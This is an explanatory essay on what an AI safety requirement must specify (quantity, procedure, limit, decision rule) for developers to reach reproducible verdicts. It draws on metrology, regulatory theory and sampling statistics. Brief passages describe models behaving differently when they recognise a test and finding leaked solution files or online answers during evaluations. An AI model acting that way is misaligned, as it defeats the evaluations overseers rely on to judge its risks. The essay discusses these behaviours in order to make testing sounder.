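# How precisely AI safety requirements must be specified to be reproducible across developers

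## What a reproducible safety requirement consists of

A safety requirement for an artificial intelligence (AI) model specifies what its developer must achieve or do to keep the model's risks within bounds. Legislatures write such requirements into law, standards bodies include them in technical standards, and the companies that build the most capable models publish their own in policies called safety frameworks. Many of these requirements depend on a test in which the developer measures something about the model, and the result determines whether it may release the model as it is or must add safeguards first. A requirement is reproducible across developers if two of them, testing equivalent models in good faith, reach the same verdict. It is not yet clear how much a requirement for AI models must specify in writing to be reproducible.

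Few people would object to the requirement that a model must not substantially help a novice build a biological weapon, but two careful developers could apply it to the same model and disagree. Suppose Developer A gives novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with access to the model and some with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of this kind across eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, a result that Developer A would probably call substantial help. Developer B takes the word "build" more literally and tests novices in a laboratory. Developer B would pass the model on a result like the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized laboratory trial in which access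 to language models did not raise the rate at which participants completed the main outcome, a sequence of tasks modelled on reverse genetics (a laboratory method that starts from a chosen genetic sequence).

The comparison is loose because the studies set different tasks, and so few people in either arm of the laboratory trial finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a real effect. Still, either design is a defensible reading of the requirement. Results also vary within each study, depending on what is measured. In the laboratory trial, participants with language models needed less time and fewer attempts to culture cells, one component of the sequence, so a developer that had chosen cell culture as its measure would have reported that the models helped. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so a developer that tested only the models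 would have recorded an even higher score.

### The four parts of a requirement

A reproducible safety requirement has four parts: a quantity, a procedure, a limit and a decision rule. The quantity is what is measured, such as the ratio of the accuracy of novices who use the model to that of novices who don't. The procedure is how it is measured. The limit is the value at which the verdict changes, and the decision rule, fixed in advance, determines whether an uncertain measurement counts as a pass or a fail.

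If a requirement doesn't specify the quantity to be measured, Developers A and B measure different things, and careful testing won't make their results comparable. If it specifies the quantity but not the procedure, one developer may recruit biology students and allow two days while the other recruits office workers and allows an hour. If it doesn't specify the limit, each developer has to decide whether "substantially" means twice as accurate or five times. The meaning of the limit also depends on the procedure, because a threefold gain in a one-hour test shows something different about a model than a threefold gain in a two-day test. A numerical limit therefore looks exact but isn't unless the rule also specifies the procedure.

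The decision rule is easy to forget. Zhang's estimate of 4.16 had a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at that level, of 2.63 to 6.87. If the requirement set the limit at a threefold gain, a developer that compares its best estimate with the limit would fail the model. A developer that fails a model only when the whole interval lies above the limit would pass it, because 2.63 is below three. The two developers would reach different verdicts even though they used the same quantity, procedure, limit and data.

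None of the four parts has to be a single exact value. A procedure may specify a permitted range, called a tolerance band, such as between ten and thirteen hours for each participant. The text of the requirement has to state the band if developers are to apply the same one.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

The vocabulary for disagreement between tests comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The International Organization for Standardization's general standard on the subject, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO 5725-1, 2023), defines precision as the closeness of agreement between independent test results under stipulated conditions. It describes two extremes, repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is precision when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment,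 within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different operators in different facilities, with different equipment, apply the same method to identical items. A method's results should vary least under the first set of conditions and most under the second.

Both definitions hold the method constant. Developers A and B, with their computer tasks and their laboratory, have no common method whose spread of results anyone could measure, so the question of reproducibility in ISO's sense does not yet arise. Much of AI testing also lacks common methods. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, says that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the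 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026, similarly says that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

ISO 5725 also covers only methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale. The share of tasks that a model completes nearly fits that description, at least when there are many tasks, but a pass-or-fail verdict does not. Two developers whose scores differ by one percentage point agree very well by the standard's measures, yet they reach opposite verdicts if the limit lies between their scores. Agreement on scores is therefore necessary for a reproducible requirement but not quite sufficient.

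Developers can also agree on a wrong result. Suppose ten developers use the same questionnaire on virology and all find that a model answers 40 percent of it correctly, when a better prompt would have drawn out 80 percent. ISO calls this kind of shared error the bias of the measurement method, defined as the difference between the average that all laboratories obtain with a method and an accepted reference value. A reference value can come from scientific theory, a certifying body or a collaborative experiment. Where none of these is available, ISO allows the mean of a specified population of measurements. Theory provides no reference value for a model's ability to help a novice, and the mean is a poor substitute because an error common to every laboratory shifts the mean too.

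Validity is the broader question of whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. Song and colleagues separate internal validity (the score reflects a real capability and not a quirk of test-taking), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and construct validity (the test captures the intended abstract concept, such as deception). A test can fail on any of these and still be reproducible. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and give an example from an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. It refused 97.8 percent of the test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity, which suggests similar safety in both areas. When they weighted these figures by how often people make such requests in practice,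 the expected rate of unrefused requests was about one in 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven in 100,000 for hate, so developers could reproduce the refusal rates exactly and still know little about exposure to harm.

Models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which is a newer threat to validity. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If every developer runs the same recognizable test, they may all get the same falsely reassuring result.

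### The parts of an AI evaluation

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the fullest recent official description of what a common method would have to specify. The network is a group of public bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance calls the full set of operating procedures the evaluation protocol. One example would be a protocol for testing whether a model can break into computers on an isolated practice network.

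The protocol begins with the model version, which a product name alone does not identify. The company hosting the model may compress it to cut costs or limit how much text it can take in at once, and the Network warns that providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The tester must also record whether the safeguards were on. A model that refuses to attack anything may look harmless, but its refusal doesn't show what it could do without its safeguards.

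A reproducible requirement also specifies the prompt, which is the written instruction that sets the task, and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and records its answers. A model with a tool for running code can attempt things that a model limited to conversation cannot. The harness also determines which shortcuts are available. Models have found solution files that testers left in the environment, or searched for the answers online, and a score obtained this way is not comparable with one obtained on a sealed network.

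The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write during an attempt (a token is a word or part of one). Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Raising either one generally improves the score, so a developer that sets a small token budget may find its model safe only because of that limit.

Sampling is the element of chance in how a model picks its words, and a setting called temperature controls it. The Network notes that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider's servers group requests together, so this setting does not make a test exactly repeatable. The advice is therefore to run several trials of each task and to state how many.

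A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. For a break-in, the grader can be a simple program that checks whether the model retrieved a hidden file. For an essay on laboratory technique, it is often another AI model with a marking scheme. The Network advises testers to check this kind of grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

The last step is aggregation, which turns many graded attempts into one figure and can change a result more than any earlier step. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 20 percent on a task and gets eleven independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once is about 91 percent, while the chance that it succeeds in a majority of attempts is about 1 percent. Testers use all three measures, and choosing between them is partly a choice of what quantity to measure. For a break-in, there is a good case for counting the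 task as solved after one success, because that may be all the attacker needs. For a medical adviser, the average would be more natural.

Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, affects the whole protocol and is hard to standardize. The Network holds that testers should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders. It does not extend this to the prompts and settings that produce the outputs, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a poor result then reveals little about what the second model can do. A requirement about dangerous capability must therefore hold either the prompt or the effort constant, and effort is much harder to specify. One rough measure of effort is time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its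 release, whereas according to a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 are often necessary.

### Why agreement matters, and the case against exactness

Outsiders have the most immediate interest in agreement. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties can hardly verify whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare thresholds across companies. In their reading, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold for cyber risk but not Google DeepMind's. In September 2026 six companies pledged at the White House to work with independent evaluators, but evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain.

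Fairness under law is another reason to make requirements reproducible. If a statute attaches a duty to a test result, and the result depends on who chose the prompts, two companies with equivalent models carry different burdens, and the heavier one may well fall on the company that tested more thoroughly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible.

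Differing requirements also affect competition between developers. Suppose Developer A holds back a model because of its own strict test, while Developer B, with a looser trigger, sells an equivalent model and claims to satisfy a similar commitment. Anterola and colleagues argue that A then comes under pressure to match B. This is an argument from incentives, but Anthropic has lent it some support by describing safety as "a collective action problem". Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure, with any company free to be stricter. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on development based on a common metric, and Reuters, in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, reported that the company's chief executive backed him. The metric was perplexity, which measures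 how well a model predicts text token by token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that developers divide text into tokens differently, so the raw figures are not comparable.

However, an exact requirement can go out of date and invite gaming. A protocol fixes its tasks and budgets, and models improve until the tasks no longer distinguish one strong model from another. Developers can also train on a known test's questions, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. Yu and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. They also found that 81 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed cover only risks defined beforehand, so a rule that named one of those benchmarks would miss other risks. Some official guidance therefore favors flexibility. ANSI's *NIST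 Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft under which organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

Keeping the questions secret partly solves this problem, since a test can be exact without being public. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text. A developer could know the quantity measured, the limit and the decision rule of such a test without seeing the questions, which would make memorizing them much harder. But the developer could not then run the test itself, so a trusted body would have to run it for everyone.

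## How precise a rule should be: arguments from law and economics

By the early 1980s, courts and a congressional committee had criticized US regulators for using vague tests, such as a liquor board's "public interest" standard, while political scientists had criticized them for imposing uniform requirements in situations where they made no sense. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver tried to work out how precise regulators should make their rules, and most of his analysis carries over to AI testing.

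### Diver's three tests of a rule

Diver judges a rule by three properties. It is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its whole audience accepts, and accessible if people can apply it to a real case without excessive effort. It is congruent if it produces the behavior the policymaker wanted.

His example is a policymaker who wants airline pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One draft bars anyone from piloting a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday, which was the US rule at the time. Everyone understands it, but many safe pilots would have to retire and some dangerous younger ones could keep flying. A second draft bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. That sounds close to the policymaker's aim, but examiners would disagree about who poses such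 a risk. A third draft consists of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other variables. The tables may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they are laborious to use.

None of the drafts is easy to repair. Adding an exception to the age limit for "reasonably healthy" pilots makes the rule vague again. An exception for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to the second draft, such as physical condition and skill, helps only slightly unless the rule specifies each factor's weight. An AI rule that told developers to "consider" elicitation, tools and the number of trials would have the same weakness.

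All three drafts have counterparts in AI. A legislature could require extra safeguards for every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Developers would mostly agree on which models the rule covers, but it would include some harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. The legislature could instead require safeguards for any model that poses an unreasonable risk of helping a novice build a biological weapon. Developers would then disagree, as Developers A and B did. Or the legislature could issue a full evaluation protocol with a limit for each kind of task. Two developers could apply the protocol in the same way if both had the staff and money to do it properly.

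Diver also suggests measuring the three properties by asking a random sample of the rule's audience to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. How often respondents agree with one another measures transparency, how often they agree with the rulemaker's intended answers measures congruence, and the average time or money they spend measures accessibility. Diver regards these measures as expensive proxies. The first is close to reproducibility across developers, with developers as the respondents and equivalent models as the cases. The main difference is that developers can get different scores even when they read the rule identically, while Diver's respondents disagree only because they read it differently.

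The experiment also shows how a rule could be perfectly reproducible but useless. Diver's extreme example is a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel. He warns that a clearer rule may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication". People who would have misapplied a vague rule with a sensible aim may instead correctly apply a clear rule that the drafter got wrong.

How precise a rule should be depends on its subject. Diver expects clear rules to do best where violations are easy to conceal or officials must settle many disputes. He expects licensing rules to give more weight to congruence, the fit between a rule and its policy aim, because officials make relatively few licensing decisions, each of them complex, and have to predict future conduct. Approving a frontier model (one at least as capable as today's best) resembles a licensing decision in those respects.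 But a developer can also quietly put too little effort into eliciting a model's capabilities, and outsiders would struggle to notice, which favors clear instructions about the test. Diver calls generalizations about the best level of precision "inherently suspect". His article grew out of a report for ACUS, the US federal advisory body on administrative procedure. ACUS was less cautious and generally favored precision in agency rules.

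He also observes that agreement becomes harder to reach as more people with different values help draft a rule, so large bodies tend to settle on open-ended wording. An AI requirement may therefore be vague only because its drafters couldn't agree on a number.

### Kaplow's count of cases

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of cost. In his vocabulary, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (Technical standards, confusingly, consist mostly of rules in this sense.)

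A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to find out in advance what people should do, but it costs less to apply. Under a standard, each person has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to investigate each case. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the saving each time somebody applies it, and n the number of times it is applied before it goes out of date. The rule costs less overall when n × s is greater than F. Speed limits easily pass this test because drivers face the same situation millions of times. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can easily learn what it requires.

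For frontier AI, n is the number of developers, multiplied by the number of models each one tests in a year and the number of years a protocol stays useful. As a made-up example, suppose six developers each test four models a year, and a detailed protocol costs $10 million more to write than a one-sentence principle but saves $500,000 each time a developer applies it. Developers must use the protocol 20 times to recover the extra cost, so it is worth writing if it lasts a year (24 uses) but not if the tasks become too easy after six months (12 uses).

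Few cases and fast-changing methods therefore favor a general principle. However, a precise rule may save much more per case than it does in traffic law. Without a common protocol, each developer has to design its own evaluation, and a regulator has to assess each design separately. If a court decides what a standard requires only after release, the decision comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that a court or regulator can find out what compliance costs. If only the developer knows, an open standard lets it overstate the cost and do less.

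Some parts of a protocol also go out of date faster than others. Developers may need new break-in tasks every few months, but rules for identifying the model version, deciding how many trials to run, and treating a confidence interval that straddles the limit could last for years and apply to every kind of test. Kaplow's argument, applied to each part separately, favors writing down the durable parts exactly and early, even for a handful of developers, and keeping the tasks out of any text that takes years to amend.

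Kaplow's encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it acquires that detail, which people often confuse. A court can develop very detailed law under a vague statute, one case at a time. For a reproducible safety requirement, the timing is decisive because two developers can follow the same procedure only if it exists before they start testing. The procedure doesn't have to be in the original statute, since another body can write it later, as long as it finishes before the tests begin.

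### Rules about means, results and management

A rule can be precise about different things. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern: planning, actions or results.

A prescriptive rule requires specific actions. US laboratory biosafety guidance, for example, specifies where to place sinks for handwashing, and an AI rule could require developers to store a model on an isolated network. An inspector only has to check whether the developer has taken the required step, so two inspectors will usually agree. But they may learn little about safety, because a developer can take the step and still have a dangerous model.

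A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. One example is a limit on how much a model may improve novices' accuracy. To check compliance, an inspector needs a measurement that both sides accept, so most of the difficulty of reproducibility arises with this type of rule. The measurement also requires a choice of baseline. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes with approval the work of Australia's Productivity Commission, which wants regulators to compare the risk of using AI with what would happen without it, rather than with zero risk. For a novice, the alternative might be an ordinary web search or an older model that is already available. A developer that chose the older model would report a smaller gain than one that chose web search.

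A management-based rule governs planning, and might require a developer to write a safety framework, follow it and keep records. An auditor then needs access to the plans and to enough of the developer's daily work to see whether staff follow them. Coglianese and Lazer consider this type of rule useful where regulators find results hard to measure and firms differ a good deal, conditions that describe frontier AI fairly well. But if Developer A sets its limit at a twofold gain and Developer B at a fivefold gain, both can comply. The auditor can reach a reproducible verdict on each company without judging their models against the same limit.

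*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that writers also call regulation by broad principles "performance-based" or "management-based", and that scholars disagree about whether the labels differ in substance. They do differ for the purposes of reproducibility, because a performance-based rule can be extremely exact. The paper gives car crash testing as an example of principle-based regulation, but US crash standards specify the test in detail, including the dummy, while leaving much of the car's design open. An AI requirement could likewise specify the measurement closely and leave training methods and safeguards to the developer.

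### When to move from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles for frontier AI, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They say the approach should probably become more rule-based over time, and that some requirements could be specific from the start. They accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, but principles need less updating, and regulators can write them before anyone knows which behavior is adequate.

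The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these are contested. The assumptions are therefore a rough guide to when the move toward rules should happen. The case for principles is strongest while the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices and can cope with legal uncertainty. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, is the reason for the close supervision.

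Two years later, some of these assumptions look weaker than others. NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 still described consistent evaluation practices as just emerging, so immaturity remains a good reason to avoid fixing every detail. Regulators' lack of expertise is a less convincing reason now that public bodies in ten jurisdictions have jointly written guidance on how to run an evaluation. The assumption that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules seems weakest for measurement. A regulator that receives six reports, each based on a different harness and token budget, can't tell whether differences in the results come from the models or only from the tests. It needs at least part of a common protocol to compare the reports, so the move to rules should come earlier for measurement than for safeguards.

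Specific wording is not always enough to make a rule reproducible. One potential rule in the chapter would require developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This is more specific than "AI systems should be safe and secure", and an inspector can easily check whether an evaluation took place. But it contains no quantity, procedure, limit or decision rule, so two developers could obey it, reach opposite conclusions about equivalent models and both release their models.

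Some later policy has moved away from specific rules. Yoo reports that in October 2025 the UK Treasury criticized regulators for adopting rule-based frameworks out of fear of criticism, because a rule protects the official who follows it. Australia's Productivity Commission has called on regulators to regulate outcomes where possible, since technology-specific rules become outdated quickly. Regulators would still need a common test, because they have to measure outcomes in order to regulate them. Yoo himself lists performance requirements and disclosed validation methods among the components of a good AI standard.

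### When the threshold becomes the target

The main objection to exact thresholds is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 when discussing monetary policy. In safety testing, a low score on a set of dangerous tasks may be good evidence that a model is harmless if nobody has tried to get a low score. Once permission to release the model depends on that score, a developer may train the model to fail those particular tasks without removing the underlying capability. Schuett and colleagues mention the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the cars' software recognized the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

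Vague rules aren't necessarily safer from gaming. A developer that chooses its own test can try several and report the one that makes its model look best. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than training on a known test, because they would have no prescribed method to compare against. A regulator may also want developers to aim at a threshold. If the test is a large and varied sample of real attempts to get around a model's safeguards, a developer that works hard to pass will probably make the model safer. The damage from aiming at a threshold depends on how much a developer can improve its score without improving what the test is meant to measure.

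Hidden test items reduce that gap, but they don't help against repeated attempts. Suppose a model fails if it solves more than 20 of 100 hidden tasks, and its true success rate is 22 percent, so it should fail. It has about a 37 percent chance of passing one test by luck. If the developer may submit five near-identical versions, each tested on new tasks, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 90 percent. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of submissions or count the earlier failures. Hidden items also don't help when a model can recognize that it is being tested.

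A regulator can also require several different indicators, such as automated tasks, a trial with human novices and an attack on the safeguards by outside experts. One shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them. But the requirement must then state exactly how to combine the results, or developers could interpret it differently. If each of five independent tests wrongly fails an acceptable model 5 percent of the time, a developer that blocks release after one failure has about a 23 percent chance of blocking that model. A developer that blocks release only after three failures would almost never block it.

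Revising a test on a schedule addresses both gaming and obsolescence, but it makes results harder to compare over time. Diver points out that amending a rule takes resources and that a bad rule harms society until it is amended. A long interval between revisions gives developers time to adapt to the test, while a short one may make the verdict depend on the month in which a developer tests its model. The body that revises the test can reduce this second problem by running the old and new versions on the same set of models to find which new score corresponds to the old limit. It should also announce when the new version takes effect before anyone knows which models will benefit.

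### A stable goal above a revisable protocol

These arguments lead to a layered design. The statute sets out the goal, who must meet it and what happens after a failure. A separate protocol contains the tasks, harness, token budget and scoring, and a technical body can replace it within weeks or months. Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule has this form, since it requires developers to evaluate models "following the protocol set forth in" another document. The design uses Kaplow's distinction between detail and timing, because developers get the detail before they test, but the legislature does not have to predict it years ahead. It also answers Diver's point about drafting costs, because a large assembly has to agree only on the goal.

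Yoo makes a related case for keeping standards out of legislation altogether. He argues that standard-setting bodies have more technical expertise than legislatures and can change course faster, and that users can choose which voluntary standard to adopt. That last advantage disappears if the aim is for all developers to reach the same verdict, because a developer that can choose its standard can choose one its model passes. To prevent this, the statute would have to make a single protocol binding.

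Whoever revises that protocol then holds much of the power. Suppose the protocol gives a model eleven attempts at each task, as in the earlier example, and counts the task as solved after one success. If a committee changed the threshold to a majority of successes, it would clear most models with a low success rate without any change to the law. Yoo concedes that standard-setting is vulnerable to industry capture and races to the bottom, but replies that government has the same weaknesses and that the choice is between two imperfect options. Capture is a particular danger in frontier AI because a large share of the people who know how to write these tests work for the companies that have to pass them.

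Published reasons, a seat for outside experts and a right of appeal would all make abuse harder. A legislature could also keep the most political choices for itself, especially the decision rule, which determines whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt when a result is uncertain. Setting the numerical limit as well would give the legislature less control than it might seem, because if the law allowed a model to solve no more than 20 percent of the tasks, a committee could relax it by choosing harder tasks.

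## The statistics of limits and tolerance bands

Even when a law fixes the limit and every developer follows the same protocol, two developers can reach opposite verdicts by chance, because each tests only a sample of the requests a model might receive. Suppose a statute allows harmful answers to at most 5 percent of a certain class of requests. Developers A and B have identical models that give harmful answers to 4 percent of that class, so both should pass. Each developer draws its own random sample of 200 prompts from the class and passes its model if it counts no more than ten harmful answers. The expected count is eight, but under the binomial distribution the chance of eleven or more is about 18 percent. The chance that one developer passes its model and the other fails it is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 30 percent.

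Disagreement is common only near the limit. With the same test and a true rate of 2 percent, the developers would reach opposite verdicts less than 1 percent of the time. At a true rate of 5 percent they would do so 49 percent of the time, and at 8 percent about 13 percent of the time. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to pass-or-fail decisions from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), similarly notes that a factory process that rarely produces items near the limit offers few opportunities for wrong decisions. AI developers may face more of them, because a company that adjusts its safeguards until the model just passes will end up with a true rate close to the limit.

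Larger samples reduce the effect of chance. If p is the true rate and n the number of prompts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 4 percent, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points with 200 prompts, 0.6 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 5,000. The two developers would disagree about 9 percent of the time with 1,000 prompts each, and less than 0.1 percent of the time with 5,000. If chance were the only cause of disagreement, a requirement could nearly eliminate disagreement by prescribing a large sample.

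### Chance and differences in protocol

The other cause of differing results is that the protocol leaves some choices to the developer. Developer A's grader might count an answer as harmful if it contains any usable step, while Developer B's grader counts only complete instructions. Their expected rates of harmful answers then differ even though their models are identical. Testing more prompts measures each rate more precisely but doesn't remove the difference.

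ISO's method for studying precision, in the second part of ISO 5725, separates these causes. It treats each test result as the sum of the average over all laboratories, the particular laboratory's deviation from that average, and random error. To estimate the sizes of the last two, an organizer sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each laboratory tests them several times within a short period. The spread of results within laboratories gives the repeatability variance (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). The spread of the laboratories' averages, after a correction for the random error left in them, gives the between-laboratory variance. The two add up:

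reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose the choices a protocol leaves open cause developers' expected rates to vary around 4 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 200 prompts, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 1.4²), or about 3.3 points. With 5,000 prompts, it is √(3² + 0.3²), or about 3.0 points. Using 25 times as many prompts therefore reduces the total standard deviation by less than a tenth. The table gives the total for other combinations.

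| Standard deviation from protocol differences | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 1 point | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 points | 3.3 points | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |

In the bottom row, the developers would still disagree more than 40 percent of the time with 5,000 prompts each, though the exact figure depends on how the expected rates are distributed. Beyond some sample size, then, only a tighter protocol helps. That size is roughly where chance and protocol differences contribute equally. With a 3-point spread from the protocol, it is about 43 prompts, so even the 200-prompt test is well past it. If a tighter protocol cut the spread to half a point, it would rise to about 1,500 prompts, and larger samples would be useful again.

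A developer can't measure the between-laboratory component alone. Developer A uses the same grader each time it repeats its test, so the repetitions show only repeatability. A confidence interval from A's own data will therefore be too narrow to predict what Developer B would find. The 3 points are an assumption. Replacing them with a measured value requires a study in which several teams test the same model, and government institutes have begun to run such studies.

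ISO's basic method for such a study is intended for procedures that laboratories have already standardized and use regularly, though it allows a preliminary estimate for newer ones. Any estimate applies only to the protocol that the laboratories followed, so if the next version uses a different grader, the organizer has to repeat at least part of the study.

### A fixed list of prompts or a wider class

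The 18 percent figure also assumes that each developer draws its own prompts. Many safety tests use a fixed list instead. If A and B run the same 200 prompts, and their models always answer the same eight harmfully and never the others, every run gives exactly 4 percent and the developers never disagree. Suppose instead that 20 of the prompts each produce a harmful answer 40 percent of the time, and the other 180 never do. The expected number of harmful answers is still eight, but each developer fails its model with a probability of about 13 percent, and they disagree about 22 percent of the time.

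A fixed list thus makes verdicts more reproducible in both cases, but those verdicts cover only the 200 prompts on the list, while the statute limits harmful answers to a whole class of requests. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a particular benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The same distinction applies to a rate of harmful answers.

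Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but different confidence intervals. The interval for benchmark accuracy only has to account for the model possibly answering the same question differently on another attempt. The interval for generalized accuracy must also account for the choice of questions, since another list might have been easier or harder. More attempts at each question shrink the uncertainty from inconsistent answers toward zero, but the tester has to add questions to reduce the uncertainty from question choice.

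In the example with 20 troublesome prompts, suppose the developers make ten attempts at each of the 200 prompts. The standard deviation of the measured rate is then about 0.35 percentage points for the fixed list and 0.92 for the wider class. Even unlimited attempts would not bring the second figure below 0.85. Now suppose that a model passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is below the 5 percent limit, and that both developers measure 4 percent. If A calculates the interval for the list, the upper end is 4.6 percent and A passes the model. If B calculates it for the class, the upper end is 5.5 percent and B fails the model. Because the same data and decision rule can give opposite results, the requirement needs to state which quantity it limits and how to calculate the interval.

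According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, evaluators commonly report the share of correct answers without saying whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider class of similar questions (generalized accuracy). A common formula for the uncertainty divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

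Keller and colleagues also tried the generalized linear mixed model, a method well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the statistician treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger population. Fitting the mixed model to the results of many AI models gives estimates of each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty.

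NIST applied the method to 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). In the comparison NIST shows for GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower intervals. The method also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted how hard the questions were for the models. A committee replacing old test items with equally difficult new ones could not safely rely on such labels.

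A set of models scored roughly 83 percent on average on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables of data and the other about judging whether logical statements are valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the logic task, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A tester estimating generalized accuracy would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeated attempts on the logic task. The average scores don't show this difference.

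It is less clear how well mixed models would work for a safety limit. They need more assumptions than simple averages, though they offer some ways to check those assumptions. The three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, where both right and wrong answers are plentiful. In a test with a harmful-answer rate of 4 percent, most prompts may never produce a harmful answer, which leaves little data to estimate their difficulty. Mixed models could still be useful for studying reproducibility, because if several developers tested the same AI models, a statistician could add a term for the developer and estimate ISO's between-laboratory variance in the same calculation.

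### Decision rules and guard bands

Developers A and B have so far used the simplest decision rule, which passes a model whenever the measured rate is within the limit. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. When the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50 percent.

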